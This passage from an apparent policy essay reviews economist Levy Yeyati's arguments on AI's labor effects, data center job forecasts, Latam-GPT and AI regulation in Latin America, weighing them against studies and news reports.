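So far neither is clearly visible in the aggregate data. *Estructura productiva, exposición a la IA y resiliencia laboral* (Cafferata, 2026), a working paper on Argentina, describes broad exposure to AI but still moderate displacement overall, with earlier pressure on junior, routine and codifiable office work. This agrees with the American payroll data on young workers. It neither supports nor contradicts Levy Yeyati, who expects the main effects after a reorganization that few firms have begun. Cafferata thinks Argentina may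 have a temporary period of resilience if investment arrives and institutions use the time to build productive capacity.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In his July 2026 column, also published by Diario de Cultura as *¿Puede la IA anticipar el futuro?* (2026), Levy Yeyati gave a general reason to distrust precise forecasts, including those made with AI. People react to a forecast they believe, and their reaction can make it false. He traced the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason.

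The column takes up a mathematical reply. Suppose 40 percent of a country's clerks would lose their jobs without a forecast, and each percentage point in the official forecast prompts enough retraining to reduce the loss by half a point. A forecast of 40 percent would then be wrong, because only 20 percent would lose their jobs. A forecast of 26.7 percent would be right, because it already allows for the retraining it prompts. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that such a forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast.

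Levy Yeyati accepts the proof but thinks its condition rarely holds, because people react in jumps. Suppose the government ignores any forecast of a loss below 30 percent, but at 30 percent or above starts a program that limits the loss to 10 percent. Any forecast below 30 percent then leads to a loss of 40 percent, and any forecast of 30 percent or more leads to a loss of 10 percent, so no forecast can be right.

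His argument is strong when one large actor responds, as in this example, but weaker when millions of firms and households do, because their jumps happen at different points and partly average out. His claim that a perfectly accurate and credible model would always prevent the event it predicts is therefore too broad. Still, governments could make his own forecast of fewer paid hours false, and he seems to want them to try. In the El Cronista interview, he said that they have to face the question within ten years or be caught unprepared.

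In the column, Levy Yeyati also warns against measuring the wrong thing. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu outbreaks from internet searches. It grossly overestimated the peak of the 2012–13 season because it couldn't distinguish searches by sick people from searches by people who had seen flu in the news. In Levy Yeyati's words, it measured attention instead of illness. Surveys that count every firm with a chatbot as an adopter risk a similar error.

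### Training, records, transfers and pensions

Most people live on what they earn, and Levy Yeyati told Brookings that labor income has to be preserved until society finds another sustainable way to distribute income. Some of his proposals aim to help people get the remaining paid work, and others aim to replace lost income.

He emphasizes training and education most. He complained to El Cronista that Argentina was debating labor reform without discussing training, although more than half of informal or independent workers lack the skills in demand. In his account, primary schools fear that AI will stunt children's thinking, secondary schools hardly discuss it, and universities are still working out how to hold exams. He wants education to focus more on experience and practical knowledge, where he thinks people complement AI best.

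Training can change who gets the available hours without creating more of them. In the example with weak demand, employers need 875 hours however well they train the applicants. Training could also speed up the fall in hours, because lack of knowledge is one of the obstacles to adoption. El Cronista reported that 49.3 percent of people in the Argentine survey who don't use AI gave lack of knowledge or doubts about its usefulness as the main obstacle. Training adds hours only if better-skilled workers help firms find new customers or new products. That is possible, but Levy Yeyati describes future labor demand as a moving target.

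Levy Yeyati also favors learning and employment records, which list a worker's courses, skills and past jobs and can be shown to any employer. They help capable workers who have no other way to prove their skills, and he expects them to be especially useful in countries divided between formal and informal jobs. But informal workers are also the hardest to document. For example, shopkeepers who pay a bookkeeper in cash would have to state in writing that they employ her illegally. An independent test of her skills would avoid this problem, but it would miss some of the practical experience he values most.

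For people who still lose income, Levy Yeyati suggests more public goods, or transfers with some kind of condition. He says governments are avoiding the subject and that only technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman want to discuss it. The main difficulty is financing. In the weak-demand example, total wages fall from 600 to 577.5 while capital's income rises from 400 to 472.5, so a government that relies on payroll taxes loses revenue just as more people need help. It would have to tax capital instead, but some of the profits from AI will go to companies abroad. Conditions are also a problem, since requiring people to work makes little sense if they are being paid because work is scarce.

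His most specific proposal, made about fifteen years ago, was to replace contributory pensions with a universal allowance on the New Zealand model, which pays older people regardless of past contributions. Many Argentines lack the years of formal, paid work that contributory pensions depend on, and more would lack them if paid hours fell. He told El Cronista that most people are devoted to the contributory system and that many would protest if everyone received the same amount.

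*Midiendo el impacto de una reforma previsional en Argentina* (2025), from the Argentine policy research center CIPPEC, describes a possible compromise: a basic benefit for all older adults, whatever their work history, with a contributory pension on top. This would still reward contributions, but the contributory pension would be smaller for people with fewer paid hours.

Levy Yeyati's earlier statements support two more objections to a universal allowance. El Cronista reported that when Argentina's social security agency announced an early-retirement scheme, he warned that pension deficits cause fiscal crises that destroy jobs. According to the same newspaper, he and other experts at a conference on population aging favored spending on children over subsidies to well-off pensioners, who would also receive a universal allowance. The government could recover some of the money by taxing the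 allowance as income, as New Zealand does, and a modest flat payment could cost less than the pensions it replaced. Any savings would depend on the size of the payment and on how long Argentina kept paying pensions that people had already earned.

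## What Latin American governments should build, buy and regulate

A government that hopes to tax the profits from AI needs some of those profits to be earned at home. Levy Yeyati's 2025 and 2026 columns for Americas Quarterly are largely about how to achieve this. He argues that AI will help Latin America develop only if the region keeps some bargaining power over foreign suppliers, trains people who can build and check the systems, and controls the data about itself. Otherwise, he expects the region to supply a resource, as it has before, while companies elsewhere earn most of the money.

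He works this out most fully for data centers, the buildings full of servers on which AI models and other online services run.

### Jobs around data centers

In his Americas Quarterly column on data centers, Levy Yeyati notes that Google is building an $850 million data center in Uruguay, Amazon has committed $5 billion to Mexico, and Microsoft is investing $2.7 billion in Brazil. He thinks the demand will last, because much of the region's electricity is clean and distant servers are slower and more expensive for local firms. But he disputes the job forecasts. Many use multipliers (the number of other local jobs that come with each data center job) from Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

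The ratio of supplier jobs to data center jobs in one region can overstate how many jobs a new center would create elsewhere. Suppose a region has 1,000 people working in data centers and 4,000 in firms that install fiber, monitor networks and manage servers. Applying that ratio to a center with 100 staff in the Mexican city of Querétaro would predict 400 more jobs. But some of the 4,000 would have worked in the region anyway. Northern Virginia, for example, was a technology hub before most of its data centers opened. A lone center in a city without such firms may also buy those services from elsewhere. All of Latin America and the Caribbean has about 1,450 megawatts of data center capacity, less than a third of Northern Virginia's 4,900.

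The type of data center matters too. Large technology companies build hyperscale centers to run their own services. Colocation centers rent out space and power, often to tenants in other countries. In Levy Yeyati's example, a New York bank that rents a server rack in Bogotá has no reason to hire IT staff there.

His evidence comes from a study of U.S. counties, which he read in a version published by Brookings. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) dated about 770 data center openings and linked them to employment records from 2003 to 2024. They compared each of 93 counties that received their first large data center between 2008 and 2024 with a "synthetic" twin. The twin is a weighted mix of counties without a large data center, and its employment had previously followed the same path as the real county's. If the county later has 1,220 information-sector jobs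 and its twin has 1,000, the estimated effect is 22 percent.

That was in fact the average effect on the information sector after six years. Total private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent. A simpler comparison, which ignores that these counties were already growing faster, puts the gain in total employment at 15 percent. This is presumably the source of Levy Yeyati's warning about estimates three times too high. For the information sector, the simpler method gives 41 percent, less than double the adjusted estimate.

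Levy Yeyati attributes the 22 percent to hyperscale campuses, but in the May 2026 version of the paper it is the average for counties of every type. Counties with only hyperscale centers gained 43 percent, and counties with only colocation centers gained nothing. Hyperscale companies choose small counties with few such jobs to begin with, so the 43 percent gain came to only about 290 jobs in the typical one.

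Bahar and Wright excluded Northern Virginia because its advantages are so unusual, so they did not test its multiplier. Their findings do support Levy Yeyati's point about density. Counties with a single large center had no statistically significant gain in information-sector jobs, while those with two or more gained about 26 percent.

Both economists have since become more cautious. In an excerpt from *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* (2026) in the magazine Site Selection, Bahar and Wright call the 22 percent their least settled finding, because hyperscale companies may simply pick places that are about to grow. *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Brookings, 2026) explains that they then enlarged the sample and changed the comparison group to places where a company had announced a data center and then cancelled it. These places are a better match because they had also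 passed the company's tests for land, power and fiber.

| | Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | Brookings, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | About 770 | About 1,500, plus 52 cancelled projects |
| Main gain | Information sector, 22% after six years | Data processing, 56%, and telecommunications, 43%, over ten years |
| Wages | Up about 3% | Unchanged |
| Jobs this implies in a typical county | About 500 in the information sector | About 100 to 200 |

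The revision strengthens Levy Yeyati's warning about inflated forecasts but weakens his hopeful claim that hyperscale campuses bring substantial spillovers and better pay.

Bahar and Wright still find a difference between the two types of data center, but their explanation for it keeps changing. They first suggested that hyperscale companies bring local suppliers with them. They then concluded in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) that most of the gap came from internet publishers and search firms locating near the servers they use, and that telecommunications jobs grew around both types. In the revised results, the difference is in telecommunications jobs. If internet firms are the main beneficiaries, a Latin American city with few of them should expect to benefit less than an American county did.

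Other American research is more favorable to data centers. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports gains in total employment, payroll and the number of businesses. To isolate the effect of the centers, it uses places where terrain once made long-distance cable routes cheap to build. Data centers almost certainly create some local jobs, but no comparable estimate for Latin America supports the large numbers in investment pitches.

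### Power, subsidies and two bargains

Brazil generates nearly 90 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, but a data center needs reliable power where it connects to the grid. Mexico's installed data center capacity grew from 115 to almost 280 megawatts in a year, and the country's data center association warns that companies are moving projects to Brazil and Chile because energy planning hasn't kept up. Levy Yeyati concludes that substations, transmission lines and faster permits will determine where the investment goes.

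Tax breaks seem to matter less. According to Brookings, state incentives come to about 2 percent of construction investment in American hyperscale counties and 62 percent in colocation counties. At those rates, if a $1 billion center brought 150 lasting jobs, the public would pay about $133,000 per job for a hyperscale center and more than $4 million for a colocation center. Virginia's tax exemption cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Levy Yeyati still considers REDATA, Brazil's new tax breaks on imported equipment, a legitimate tool, provided they help local firms grow up around the centers.

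He proposes a bargain for Brazil, Mexico and Chile, whose markets are large enough to attract hyperscale companies. They should grant land, power and permits in return for measurable targets for local hiring and suppliers, grid improvements that also serve households, and access to computing for universities, startups and public bodies. They should settle these terms before the companies arrive. The American figures suggest that the grid connection gives governments more leverage than the subsidy, because a hyperscale company needs the connection and would often come without the subsidy. Competition between neighbors is the bargain's main weakness, because a company can build in Chile if Mexico demands too much, as the warning from the Mexican association shows.

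Levy Yeyati recommends that smaller countries share data centers. After a cyberattack in 2007, Estonia saw the danger of keeping all its records at home, and in 2017 it agreed with Luxembourg to store copies of government registries in a facility there that remains under Estonian law. A 2018 law in Bahrain lets foreign parties keep data there under their own jurisdiction. A small Latin American country could use a center in São Paulo, Santiago or Bogotá under a similar arrangement, rather than as an ordinary customer of a foreign company.

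Storing records in a neighboring country would protect them well against a court order or a disaster at home. It would protect them less against the host, which controls the building and its electricity, so the two countries would have to stay on good terms through changes of government. Legal control of a registry also doesn't give a country the computing power or staff to do anything new with it. Levy Yeyati partly answers this by asking governments to invest in public data that markets won't assemble, such as usable health records, land registries and satellite images. He thinks that without such data, a data center only rents out computing power.

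### Whether to chase data centers at all

The Inter-American Development Bank's *Capturing the Data Center Opportunity in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) argues that governments should attract data centers. The bank expects the industry to bring well-paid work, foreign investment, tax revenue and stronger "digital sovereignty", and advises governments to fix infrastructure, simplify rules and train workers. Levy Yeyati agrees with most of that advice, but he thinks a country gets sovereignty only by negotiating for it. His argument is better on this point, since a foreign company's servers don't come under local control just because they are in the country. The bank's case is stronger on tax revenue, which a data center can generate with hardly any employees, unless the government has already given it up through tax breaks.

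A different objection is that companies' capacity to adopt new technology is a bigger obstacle in the region than infrastructure. Raúl Katz of Columbia University, who co-wrote a study of AI investment for the United Nations' economic commission for the region, made this point to Oppenheimer in *The AI revolution is leaving Latin America behind*. More than 95 percent of the region's companies are small or medium-sized, and most lack the money or skilled staff. Katz would build technology institutes to help them, as Germany and Japan do. His argument fits the evidence that many firms in the region use AI but few gain much from it, and Levy Yeyati's own view that gains depend on reorganization. Governments would have to weigh such institutes against tax breaks for servers, because the same money can't fund both.

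In a reply to Levy Yeyati's November 2024 interview in La Nación, the San Andrés professor counted nine large data centers in Brazil, six in Chile and two in Argentina, and blamed Argentina's lag on legal uncertainty and conditions that discourage big investments. The professor thought climate mattered little, since Brazil is warm and still leads the region. Argentina also had 105 AI companies, against 750 in Brazil and 204 in Mexico. The professor thought Argentina could develop applications for health, manufacturing and farming, but that the large models they run on would come from the United States, China and a few European countries.

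Levy Yeyati's later column is consistent with this. He puts Argentina's share of the region's data centers at 8.2 percent, behind Brazil, Chile and Mexico, and leaves Argentina off his list of countries that can plausibly attract hyperscale investment.

The professor also disputed the comparison between the World Bank's and the IMF's job forecasts, arguing that the World Bank's concerned machine learning, which threatens routine work, while the IMF's concerned generative AI, which reaches more creative work. The second threat would therefore add to the first rather than cancel it. If the professor is right, Latin American governments have less reason for relief than Levy Yeyati's reversal suggests.

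### Cheap models and two suppliers

Few countries in the region could afford to train a leading AI model from scratch. Levy Yeyati and Guilera saw an opportunity for the region when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals. They argued in Americas Quarterly that a model able to run on mid-range hardware would let poorer countries build their own applications, and that Mexico or Colombia could become AI hubs without especially cheap energy.

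They also feared a new dependence. A Latin American service that relied on DeepSeek might send its users' data to China, reproduce a Chinese view of the world, and stop working if Beijing restricted access, much as Washington had restricted China's access to chips. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so a ministry can keep its users' data and its access to the model by running a copy on its own machines. The copy would still have the same bias, and the ministry would need skilled staff and suitable chips to run it.

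AI hardware has not spread across Latin America as they hoped. Brazil has 87.7 percent of the region's specialized AI processors and 92 percent of its computing capacity, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), which reports on a regional index. Germany has 29 times as much computing capacity as Brazil.

By August 2025, Levy Yeyati had widened the argument into a call for "digital non-alignment". The White House wanted to export complete packages of American AI, while China was offering AI as a global public good. In Americas Quarterly, he urged Latin American governments to deal with both, as non-aligned countries did in the Cold War, and to pool research money and agree on common standards for what they buy.

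The common standards are the most important part, because being free to choose a rival is worth little if switching is expensive. Suppose a government pays an American company 100 for a service, a Chinese company offers it for 90, and moving the records and retraining the staff would cost 15. Switching would cost 105, so the American company can ignore the offer. If shared standards cut the cost of moving to 5, switching would cost 95, and the American company would have to lower its price to keep the contract.

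Political risks can also outweigh a lower price. Levy Yeyati concedes that Mexico has less room than Brazil to adopt Chinese standards, because the United States regards them as a security threat. A common front would therefore have to include countries that face quite different risks, and Brazil alone owns nearly all of their computing power.

### Latam-GPT

His main example of non-alignment is Latam-GPT, a language model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) developed with about 60 institutions from 15 countries. In August 2025, he wrote that regional institutions controlled its data and plans, while its infrastructure came from both American cloud companies and Huawei.

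The DeepSeek column gave June 2025 as the launch date for Latam-GPT. Chile launched the model on February 10, 2026, at a cost of only $550,000, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). The weights came out on June 1, 2026, almost a year late. CENIA built the model on Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, and trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. The model now runs on the cloud of Microsoft, which has promised $250,000 in computing credits until February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). CENIA plans to move training to a supercomputer in northern Chile, but so far the project looks much less balanced between the powers than Levy Yeyati described.

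CENIA released LatamGPT's weights without test results, so the language-model researcher vgaraujov compared the model in Spanish with the version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions and with two newer, smaller models (*What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, 2026).

| Test (score in percent) | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: Latin American culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
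| Trueque: culture, questions reviewed by people | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT scored two or three points higher than Llama on regional culture and almost 16 points lower on academic reasoning. The tester suspects that the extra training erased some of Llama's knowledge, but confirming this would require an unreleased intermediate version. CENIA, which developed Latam-GPT, also created CHOCLO, the test on which the model came first.

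Given these results, few firms would choose Latam-GPT for general work. TeleSemana describes it as a base for future services, and one Chilean company plans to use it for customer service because it handles local slang. The data may stay useful longer than the model, since the tester suggests that the region could use its collected texts and tests to improve any model, including next year's. This supports Levy Yeyati's advice to invest in public data more than it supports training a regional model. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* says the project's future depends on long-term investment and institutions that can sustain it, which $550,000 will not provide.

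### Four questions for regulators

Levy Yeyati wants an alternative to copying the region's AI rules from Brussels or leaving them to Silicon Valley. He and Ángeles Cortesi set one out in *AI regulation* (Levy Yeyati and Cortesi, 2024), a guide for legislators, and he summarized it in Americas Quarterly as four questions about purpose, risk, approach and context.

Take a lender that uses AI to score street vendors who have no payslips.

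- **Purpose:** is the rule meant mainly to protect applicants or to widen access to credit?
- **Risk:** a wrong refusal can ruin a small business, so the system needs more scrutiny than one that schedules meetings.
- **Approach:** the regulator could publish principles, set technical standards, or let the lender try the system under supervision in a "sandbox".
- **Context:** a rule requiring proof of formal income, which might be harmless in Denmark, would exclude most of the vendors.

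The questions make it harder to adopt a foreign law without thinking, but they don't settle what to do when the answers conflict, for example when stricter protection leads the lender to stop serving vendors.

Levy Yeyati wants rules that change quarterly, but he also says that many governments lack the staff to audit AI or enforce any rules, and frequent changes would make this shortage worse. His remedies are shared regional training, oversight labs at universities and, in Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers*, national AI safety units for high-risk systems. These make sense, but it would be safer to have them in place before the rules start changing quarterly.

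In June 2025, he called the next 18 months, through December 2026, critical. Brazil then had the region's most developed AI bill, which sorts systems by risk. The Senate had passed it on December 10, 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024), and the lower house received it in March 2025. In June 2026, the president of the lower house postponed the vote to seek an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put the vote off until after the elections. Meanwhile, companies had to meet strict demands from Brazil's electoral court, which suggests that an existing authority with a narrow task can act sooner than a legislature writing a general law.

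Chile changed direction when President José Antonio Kast decided to replace the entire text of a bill that his predecessor Gabriel Boric's government had proposed on the European model. Kast's science minister called the old bill incongruous, and the government looked to the United States and Singapore for ways to encourage investment, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). Experts told Corvalán, in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026), that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. By November, the bill was advancing in the Senate with the stated aim of regulating each technology in proportion to its context and actual impact, CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reported.

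That aim resembles Levy Yeyati's questions about risk and context, although Chile may only have exchanged one foreign model for another. He was right that the split between American and European regulation would give the region more choice. His deadline is harder to defend, because the region's two leading bills spent most of the 18 months delayed or under revision, and nothing so far shows that Brazil or Chile has lost the chance to write its own rules.
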